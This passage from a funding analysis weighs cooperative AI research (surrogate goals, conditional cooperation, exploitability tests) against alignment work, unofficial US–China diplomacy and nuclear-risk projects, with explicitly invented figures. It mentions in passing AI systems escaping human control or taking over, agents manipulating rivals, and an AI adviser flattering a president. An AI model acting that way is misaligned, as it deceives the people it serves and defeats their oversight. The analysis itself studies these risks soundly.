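| Washington refuses and Beijing carries out the threat | −2 | −50 | 0 |

If Washington's agent refuses 30% of the time, Beijing can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4 from either threat. Washington can expect −22 from the ordinary threat and −7 from the surrogate one. Whatever the chance of refusal, Beijing does equally well with either threat, and Washington never does worse with the surrogate one.

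In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build agents with surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat. In one, a fraudulent company threatens a restaurant owner, either with damaging rumours or with burning its own money. They wanted models to give in to both threats equally often.

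Simply explaining the idea to a model worked badly. Training the model further on examples worked well, as did splitting the job into three separate prompts. In the three-prompt version, the model checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and then responds to a prompt that doesn't mention surrogate goals. This version also had the fewest side effects. When money was burning but nobody was making a threat, it changed the model's choices by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained model.

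The study makes real progress on an idea that Clifton, one of its co-authors, listed in his 2020 agenda as little discussed. The Center on Long-Term Risk paid for part of the work. The models it used, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, are long out of date. Oesterheld and colleagues also point out that real threats can involve third parties, and that a target may have better options than giving in or refusing, which makes it unclear what the matching response to a surrogate threat would be.

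Surrogate goals face more basic obstacles in war between states. The threatener has to believe that the target cares about the surrogate, and no president would drop a tariff because Beijing had threatened to burn its own money. Carrying out the surrogate threat also has to hurt the threatener as much as carrying out the real one would, because otherwise it could make more threats. For a nuclear power, most of that harm would come from retaliation, so Beijing might have to threaten to sink part of its own fleet. Surrogate goals also do nothing to prevent preventive war, because a government that bombs a rival's data centres is trying to destroy them rather than win a concession.

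Another proposal in Clifton's agenda, drawn from Powell, is to simulate a war instead of fighting it. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. War then has an expected value of 40 for the stronger side and 20 for the weaker. If they instead let a simulator they both trust decide who gets the territory, the expected values rise to 60 and 40. But the loser of the simulation gets nothing and could still expect 40 from a real war if it is the stronger side, or 20 if it is the weaker, so it has an incentive to fight anyway. Like surrogate goals, the proposal works only if something binds the parties to the result.

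### From the laboratory to a crisis

Any of these methods can prevent a war only if several steps succeed in sequence. The figures below are made up, and each one assumes that the steps above it succeeded.

| Step | If humans decide | If states delegate more |
|---|---|---|
| The method works outside the laboratory | 50% | 50% |
| Leading developers adopt it | 40% | 40% |
| One rival's government uses those models in crises | 50% | 50% |
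| The other rival's government does too | 40% | 40% |
| The AI's recommendation decides what happens | 5% | 50% |
| All five | 0.2% | 2% |

If a method halved the chance of war in the crises it reached, it would cut the risk from crises by 0.1% while humans make the decisions and by 1% if states delegated more decisions to AI. The earlier estimate that AI errors add 0.4 percentage points to the chance of war already allows for how often an error sways leaders, so a funder who starts from it should leave out the last step. The first four steps come to 4%, so halving the errors would remove 0.008 percentage points, or about 0.05% of the total war risk. That is about a seventh of the earlier guess for research on credible promises.

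The fourth step is too strict for some methods. Making only the American system less prone to false alarms would reduce the risk, because a crisis can start from a mistake on either side. Counting that benefit might double the result, which would still be tiny.

There is some evidence that a change OpenAI made to its models could reach American national security agencies. Elbaum and Panter report that these agencies have begun using commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT. However, a ministry that retrained a model could lose the change without noticing. The Chinese government is unlikely to rely on American models in a crisis, so the method would have to spread to Chinese developers through published research, which is possible because most of this work is public.

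Researchers also know very little about what ministries need. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened the titles and abstracts of almost 80,000 papers and found only 12 that tested AI on statecraft. Seven of those used games such as *Diplomacy*. Governments may also run secret tests, which the count would miss. But a research team that never learns how a ministry uses its models can't find out whether its method still works there. Pozniak and Sania suggest starting from specific tasks that officials do, such as spotting signs of escalation, and comparing how people perform with and without AI.

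A small grant from the Foundation addresses this part of the chain. In 2025, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, received 373,000 kronor for a first study of the risks that interacting AI agents pose to international security, partly to make diplomats aware of them. The grant cost less than a fifth as much as the Harvard project, and it may have done more to bring these risks to a ministry's attention than another laboratory result would have.

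The last step in the argument is the weakest. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear weapons. As long as leaders make the decisions and AI is one source of advice among many, bad AI advice causes few wars, so better AI would prevent few. If governments let agents run cyber defence or direct fleets of drones, an agent's disposition could determine whether a clash grows before any human has read a report. Such delegation would increase both the danger and the value of the research.

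That is a reason to start early, since research takes years and a government might delegate quickly under pressure. However, Oesterheld and colleagues trained their models in April 2024 and published in April 2026, by which time developers had replaced those models several times. Tests and training methods that other teams can rerun on each new generation are therefore more likely to be useful when they are needed than methods that depend on the quirks of one model, which will be useless by then.

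### If only one side's systems cooperate

Cooperative AI research could make war more likely if American developers succeed in making their systems cooperative and Chinese developers don't try. An American system that always looked for compromise might tempt Beijing to demand more.

The arms-race game in Clifton's agenda shows how this could happen. In each round, both sides score −1 if they both hold back and −2 if they both arm. If only one arms, it scores 0 and the other scores −3. If one side always holds back over ten rounds, its rival scores 0 by arming every time and −10 by never arming, so the rival does best to arm.

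Now suppose the cooperative side holds back in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. A rival that always arms gets 0 once and −2 nine times, for a total of −18, while one that always holds back gets −10. Under this strategy, known as conditional cooperation, exploiting the other side leaves the rival worse off than cooperating, even if the rival is not well-meaning.

Piche and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was so cooperative that greedy agents learned to exploit it. When a greedy agent trained against their reciprocal agent instead, it failed to exploit that agent and learned to cooperate. Developers can check before release whether an agent is easy to exploit. *SODE* (2026) measures how far an agent's willingness to cooperate falls after its partner has exploited it. An agent that cooperates 90% of the time after mutual cooperation and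 20% of the time after a betrayal has a drop of 70 percentage points. A drop near zero would be a warning that other agents could easily exploit it.

If two sides practise conditional cooperation by copying each other's last move, and one arms by mistake, they take turns exploiting each other from then on, with an average loss of 1.5 a round instead of 1. A collision between two ships could start such a cycle, so a good strategy has to forgive some apparent betrayals. Conditional cooperation is also weaker when the players know which round is the last, because nobody can punish a betrayal in that round. GPT-5.2's aggression near known deadlines in Payne's wargame fits this pattern. Conditional cooperation fails completely if the first betrayal is decisive, because a country that has lost its nuclear deterrent can't respond in the next round.

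So making only one side's agents cooperative would be dangerous if it meant they gave in, but much less so if it meant they checked evidence before escalating and answered restraint with restraint. A funder should ask applicants to test their agents against a determined exploiter as well as against copies of themselves. Governments would probably insist on such tests anyway, because no defence ministry would keep a system that its rival could exploit.

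Another approach is to change the rules under which agents interact so that even selfish agents benefit from cooperating. *CoopEval* (2026) compares mechanisms for doing this in more than 20 social dilemmas, partly because earlier studies had found that models trained to reason at length cooperate less. Such mechanisms don't depend on either side's goodwill, but someone has to enforce them, and nobody can do that between great powers.

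### When better strategy helps an aggressor

An agent that understands its rival well enough to find a fair deal can also work out how much it could extort. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) acknowledges that techniques for steering other agents towards cooperation also let an agent manipulate others for its own advantage. Pozniak and Sania warn that tests could also help a government improve a system it meant to use for coercion.

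AI that helps an aggressor judge how much its target will concede could increase the total risk of war. Each threat should be less likely to end in fighting, but threats also become more rewarding, so the aggressor might make more of them. If a government makes 10 serious threats in a decade and each has a 2% chance of leading to war, the total risk of war is 18%. If better AI cuts the chance to 1% per threat but the government makes 30 threats, the total risk rises to 26%.

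How much harm a project could do depends on what it publishes. An aggressor could gain a great deal from a method for predicting when an opponent will give in, but would gain little from one for recognising false alarms. Training agents to respond firmly to exploitation falls in between, because it protects a target but might also help an aggressor hold out for more. Our university team should agree with the funder beforehand on what to withhold if its protocol turns out to make threats more effective.

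## The size of the case and how it compares with other spending

A commitment protocol that favours promises over threats would still be a poor use of $300,000 if it could barely reduce the risk of extinction, or if another project would reduce that risk more cheaply. To estimate the possible reduction, the funder can start by multiplying three numbers: the chance that a war causes an existential catastrophe, AI's share of that risk, and the fraction of AI's share that the research could remove if it succeeded and governments used it.

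| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe directly from war this century | 0.05% | 2% | 80,000 Hours |
| Share of that risk due to AI | 10% | 50% | illustration |
| Part of AI's share that research could remove | 5% | 30% | illustration |
| All three multiplied | 0.00025% | 0.3% | |

Research could affect a risk of about 1 in 330 in the highest result and 1 in 400,000 in the lowest, a 1,200-fold difference. Only the first range is a published estimate.

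The risk from war contributes most to the spread, because its high value is 40 times its low one. If the funder knew that risk exactly, the highest result would be only 30 times the lowest. It would be 240 times the lowest if the funder instead knew AI's share exactly, and 200 times if it knew the reach of research. But a better estimate of the risk from war would raise or lower the value of every project that prevents war, so it wouldn't help much in choosing between them. The two illustrative inputs, AI's share and the reach of research, matter more for that choice.

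The rough estimates for specific methods fall just below both illustrative ranges. Fear of a rival's AI and AI errors in a crisis together made up about 9% of the chance of a US–China war before 2035. Research on credible promises and on the behaviour of AI agents might remove about 4% of that portion, or 0.4% of the total war risk. These shares would grow if fear of AI turned a crisis over Taiwan into a war, or if governments let AI make more military decisions, so the illustrative ranges fit a plausible future better than the present.

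### What an extra $10 million would have to achieve

The joint call for proposals in 2026 was worth up to $10 million. To judge whether another $10 million would be well spent, the funder needs to know what the same money could do elsewhere. Suppose, as an invented figure, that other projects can cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for every $1 billion. Then $10 million would cut it by 0.0001 percentage points, or one in a million.

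| Estimate | Risk that research could reach | Share that $10 million must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.00025% | 40% |
| Built up from specific methods | 0.0008% | 12.5% |
| Midpoint of the ranges | 0.0087% | 1.2% |
| Highest | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The midpoint is the geometric mean of the lowest and highest results. The second row multiplies the 0.4% by a 0.2% existential risk from war. This 0.2% is twice the 0.1% estimated earlier for an extinction-level war, because lasting damage short of extinction might add another 0.1%.

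In the second row, $80 million would have to buy everything the field could ever achieve against war. That isn't absurd for a small field, but it leaves little room for projects that fail or that no government uses. If other projects were ten times as effective as assumed, $10 million would have to remove 125% of the risk, which is impossible. At the midpoint, $10 million would have to remove 1.2% of the risk, which seems achievable, and only 12% if other projects were ten times as effective.

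### Alignment research as a rival

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people in charge of them want. It is the obvious alternative to cooperative AI research for a funder worried about extinction. Two debates among AI safety researchers are directly relevant to the choice.

One debate began when a newsletter in the field reviewed Clifton's agenda. The reviewer thought the agenda made sense under a suffering-focused ethics in which s-risks, or risks of suffering on a vast scale, matter far more than extinction. An AI system that doesn't care about people would have little reason to make them suffer rather than get rid of them, so conflict and carried-out threats seemed the most plausible route to such suffering. But for people who think s-risks are worse than extinction without completely outweighing it, the reviewer expected other technical safety research to do more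 good, because a system that doesn't care about us seemed both a more likely danger and one that technical work could more easily prevent.

The colleague who summarised the agenda for the newsletter was more favourable, because they thought better cooperation would help in many scenarios and under most moral views. A reader added that people who supervise an AI system also need to know when its commitments are credible, so some of the agenda could help with alignment. The reviewer accepted that the agenda had some other uses, but still recommended different work.

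The reviewer's argument is a good reason not to fund the agenda as a defence against AI takeover. It doesn't address a war between states, so it leaves open how much the research could do to prevent one.

The other debate concerned stories in which companies deploy AI systems that serve their owners, competition gradually erodes human control, and people eventually can't survive in the economy those systems run, even though no single system rebels. The researcher who told these stories wanted more work on cooperation. A critic replied that aligning single systems well would largely solve the problem, because people in the stories accept badly aligned systems in return for other advantages, and progress on alignment would make that trade less tempting. The critic also expected well-aligned AI systems to have much the same trouble coordinating as humans do, so improving cooperation between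 existing people and institutions would usually be more valuable than studying groups of AI systems that learn together.

The storyteller answered that companies will deploy a system once it is reliable enough to give its owner an advantage, which may be far less reliable than everyone else needs. The storyteller and the critic agreed that better cooperation would help humanity deal with almost any threat, including AI. The critic thought such general improvements were typically less cost-effective for alignment than direct work, though helping with so many other problems adds a lot to their value.

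For great-power war, the best answer to the critic is that aligning an AI system doesn't change what its owners want. A missile defence system that obeys its generals perfectly is well aligned, and a rival nuclear power would fear it. Progress on alignment could even make a preventive war more tempting, because a superintelligence is a more useful weapon if its makers can control it.

A war could also wreck alignment efforts by leading countries to rush AI systems into use and by ending US–China cooperation on safety. Preventing the war would then protect the alignment work that other funders had already paid for.

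Both answers are good reasons to prevent war, but they don't show that cooperative AI is the best way to do it. Alignment research would also prevent some wars. An AI adviser that flatters a president or misreads a radar signal is failing the person it serves, and fixing it is largely a matter of making one system reliable. The case for cooperative AI is strongest for wars that start even when both sides' systems work as intended.

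### Putting numbers on the comparison

If alignment research could remove at most half of the risk of extinction through AI, the most it could remove is 1.5 percentage points using the AI experts' median of 3% from the 2022 tournament, or 0.19 points using the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The equivalent figure for cooperative AI is about 0.0043 points, since half of its midpoint is extinction risk. The figure for alignment research is therefore about 350 times as large using the experts' median and about 44 times as large using the superforecasters'.

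Cooperative AI is a small field, so each extra dollar increases its funding by a larger proportion than it would in a bigger field. FAR.AI, a single AI safety organisation, secured commitments in 2025 worth twice the Cooperative AI Foundation's original $15 million (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). AI companies also pay for alignment work because they need products that do what customers ask. OpenAI, for example, does its own alignment research and contributes to a fund for independent researchers.

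Suppose cooperative AI receives $20 million a year and alignment research $1 billion, and raising either budget by 1% removes the same share of the risk that field can address. The university team's $300,000 would raise the cooperative AI budget by 1.5% and the alignment budget by 0.03%, so it would remove 50 times as large a share of the addressable risk in cooperative AI as in alignment.

| | AI experts' view | Superforecasters' view |
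|---|---|---|
| Alignment's advantage in reachable risk | 350 times | 44 times |
| Cooperative AI's advantage from being small | 50 times | 50 times |
| Result at the midpoint | alignment is 7 times better | the two are about equal |
| Result with the estimate from specific methods | alignment is 75 times better | alignment is about 10 times better |

The last row uses 0.1% × 0.4% = 0.0004% as the extinction risk that cooperative AI can reach. Adding the catastrophes that a war would make more likely might double that figure, which is too little to change either result in that row. (Those catastrophes include AI takeover, so the funder shouldn't also credit alignment research with preventing the same ones.)

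The budgets and the rate of progress are assumptions, but alignment research does better than cooperative AI research under most reasonable values for them. Cooperative AI research can compete only if the risk of extinction from AI is fairly low and the war-related risk it can reduce is well above the estimate from specific methods.

### Other ways to prevent the same war

Cooperative AI research also competes for funding with other ways of preventing the same war, most of which have the advantage of addressing more causes. A hotline can help whether a crisis began with a software error, a drunken captain or a fishing dispute, whereas research on AI agents helps only with the part of the risk that comes from AI. If that part is between 10% and 50% of the total, the hotline applies to two to ten times as much risk.

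Unofficial diplomacy, often called Track II, brings together scientists, retired officials and other experts from rival countries, who then brief their governments. A session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, according to Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. The cost of the university project would cover one to three sessions.

The best example of unofficial diplomacy helping to prevent a US–China war comes from 2020, when some Chinese officers apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials passed on these fears through unofficial dialogues, that the message reached the Pentagon, and that American leaders then told their Chinese counterparts no attack was coming. This is one person's account, and the fears might have reached Washington without the dialogues.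 Even so, nobody can yet point to a similar case for cooperative AI.

Dialogues can also bring technical ideas to governments. During the Cold War, talks on banning nuclear tests stalled because the Soviet Union didn't want foreign inspectors on its territory. Scientists at the Pugwash conferences, a series of unofficial East–West meetings, proposed sealed seismic detectors that could tell an earthquake from a secret explosion. Governments never used the detectors, but American officials credited the idea with helping to break the deadlock before the Limited Test Ban Treaty. If the university team's protocol ever helps two governments trust each other, it may well reach them through a similar meeting.

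The evidence that unofficial diplomacy works is weak. One statistical study found that official mediation was 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks accompanied it, but organisers may choose disputes that were easier to settle anyway. Unofficial talks could also do harm if a participant exaggerated a country's military abilities and made its rival more afraid, or if the talks interfered with official diplomacy. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* warns that projects in this area often have large downside risks.

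### How crowded the field is

Published assessments seem to disagree about how much work already goes into preventing great-power war. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 13,000 people in American government, universities and think tanks work on the most relevant issues, compared with an earlier estimate of 400 people working on existential risks from AI. But Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* puts philanthropic funding for unofficial diplomacy involving the United States at just $1–4 million a year.

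Both claims can be true. Most of the 13,000 come from a guess that 5% of 250,000 American officials work on the right problems, and few of those officials can spend a week talking privately to Chinese AI scientists. So a funder who pays for general foreign policy research is supporting work that many people already do, while far fewer work on US–China talks about AI agents. But Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on giving, is one of the largest funders of such talks, so it isn't a neutral judge of how badly they need money.

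These projects may lack organisers who can get the right people into a room, and not just money. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* shows that the fund took in about $8.3 million in 2025, granted about $1.7 million to ten projects and still had about $7.5 million in early December. However, much of the money had arrived late in the year, and the fund expected to spend most of the balance over the following quarters.

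| What the fund paid for in 2025 | Grant |
|---|---|
| US–China talks on AI and biology, and on advanced AI | $200,000 |
| US–China–Russia talks on nuclear weapons and strategy | $250,000 |
| Planning for US–China talks on superintelligence | $140,000 |
| Research and advocacy on how to end a nuclear war | $400,000 |
| Adding AI to a course for arms control negotiators | $100,000 |
| Expertise on AI and biosecurity for the US government | $150,000 |

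Nuclear risk reduction has more money but also more applicants. In 2025 several funders, including Founders Pledge, pooled their money in the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Its first open call drew nearly 500 applications, and it funded 12 of them with $5.44 million. With about 40 applications for every grant, some good projects probably went unfunded, though we can't tell how many.

Unlike most cooperative AI research, the study of how to end a nuclear war could also save lives after prevention has failed. If two countries have each fired one nuclear weapon, a plan for stopping there could prevent hundreds more launches. The project also covers how AI agents and AI-assisted negotiation might affect such a war, so it overlaps with cooperative AI and may be more likely to reach the officials who would use the results.

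Hotlines are harder for a charity to fund because only governments can open them, and Founders Pledge quotes a description of military communications between the United States and China as "notoriously unreliable". A funder can pay for research on why officials don't answer hotline calls, or on what the new AI incident channel should carry. That channel had no public rules in mid-November 2026, so a good proposal might have had unusual influence, though officials may already have been writing the rules in private.

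Policy work can also reduce the risk that AI causes a war, without any new technology. 80,000 Hours thinks implementing policy is a bigger bottleneck in this field than research, and that people who understand both AI and international relations are especially scarce. Training one person who later drafts the US position on AI incidents could matter more than developing a new protocol, though most people who receive such training will never have that job.

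### Which of these looks better

On the rough figures used earlier, if cooperative AI cut the war risk by 0.4%, the 15% chance of a US–China war before 2035 would fall by 0.06 percentage points. In an earlier example, human misjudgement accounted for 4 of those 15 points. Unofficial diplomacy would achieve the same reduction if better communication prevented just 1.5% of the wars caused by misjudgement.

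Nobody has shown that dialogues can do this, but the target is low, and they might help in a case like the 2020 war scare. Official talks on AI have made unofficial ones less essential for now. But the official talks depend heavily on Trump and Xi, and an unofficial group could keep meeting if the next US president ended them. For a funder whose only aim is to prevent a US–China war, a well-connected dialogue on AI looks like a better use of $300,000 than a typical cooperative AI project.

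Funding cooperative AI research may still not be the best way to prevent extinction. 80,000 Hours guesses that cutting the chance of great-power conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than cutting a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. Preventing war reduces five dangers at once, from nuclear weapons to AI, but if all five mattered equally, the work would still be only half as effective as work on one of them. The factor of ten is a rough guess, but it weakens the case for both diplomacy and cooperative AI, and strengthens the case for the pandemic prevention the funder was first considering.

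### How the answer changes with the funder's values

The comparison so far has mostly counted extinction. The table shows how cooperative AI research compares with other funding options by that measure, and how its standing would change if the funder counted other outcomes.

| What the funder counts | Against alignment | Against diplomacy and hotlines | Against nuclear work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | weakest | behind | strongest on grounds of survival |
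| All existential catastrophes | rises slightly | little change | falls slightly |
| Ordinary deaths from a large war | rises | little change | falls |
| Extra weight for suffering | rises a lot | rises a lot | rises a lot |

Counting only extinction weakens the case for funding work on nuclear risk more than the case for funding cooperative AI, because even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Cooperative AI might help prevent a war fought with engineered pathogens or machines that no one controls, which would be more likely to kill everyone. Alignment research has the strongest case by this standard, because a system that escapes human control could go on killing after any war had ended.

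A funder who counts all existential catastrophes should also care about permanent dictatorship. Alignment research helps less with this risk, since a dictator would want obedient AI systems too. Verification tools could prevent such a dictatorship by stopping any country from gaining a decisive lead, and cooperative AI research would deserve a small part of the credit. However, counting all existential catastrophes also strengthens the case for alignment, because AI systems could take control permanently without killing everyone. It strengthens the case for nuclear work too, because a nuclear war is more likely to cause the permanent collapse of civilisation than extinction.

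Counting ordinary deaths changes the comparison with alignment much more. Superforecasters' 4% chance that nuclear weapons kill more than a tenth of humanity implies, with 8 billion people alive, an expected toll of at least

0.04 × 800 million = 32 million deaths

The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction through AI comes to about 30 million expected deaths. By their estimates, AI is about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but it would cause no more expected deaths. By the experts' estimates, AI would cause nearly four times as many expected deaths as nuclear weapons, 240 million against 64 million.

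If cooperative AI could prevent 0.4% of those 32 million deaths, it would save an expected 128,000 lives. Suppose the funder could instead save one life for every $5,000 it spent on health programmes in poor countries. An extra $10 million for cooperative AI would need to save 2,000 lives to do as well, or 1.6% of those 128,000. That seems achievable, although the calculation applies an estimate for US–China war to every nuclear war this century.

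Counting these deaths would strengthen the case for diplomacy just as much, and the case for nuclear work more. Keeping a nuclear war to ten explosions rather than a thousand could save hundreds of millions of people while hardly affecting the chance of extinction. Counting these deaths should matter less to a funder who gives great weight to the generations who would live if humanity survived, since to that funder extinction would mean the loss of far more than 8 billion lives.

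Giving extra weight to suffering helps the case for cooperative AI most, but mainly for reasons unrelated to a US–China war. Suppose the chance of an s-risk through conflict between AI systems is 0.01%, the chance of extinction through AI is 3%, and a grant of a given size would remove the same share of either risk. Grants to reduce the two risks would be equally good if the s-risk were 300 times as bad as extinction. If the cooperative AI grant instead removed 50 times as large a share of its risk, because the field is small, the s-risk would need to be only six times as bad. The 0.01% is invented, but the example suggests that someone could favour the field without the extreme view that suffering outweighs everything else.

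Such a funder would also choose different projects. Surrogate goals and research on spite would become more attractive, while secure chips, hotlines and nuclear diplomacy would matter mainly if they also made conflicts between future AI systems less likely. Some s-risks wouldn't come from conflict. For example, a peaceful humanity could take factory farming to other planets, and AI systems that bargained perfectly with one another wouldn't prevent that if nobody involved cared about the animals.
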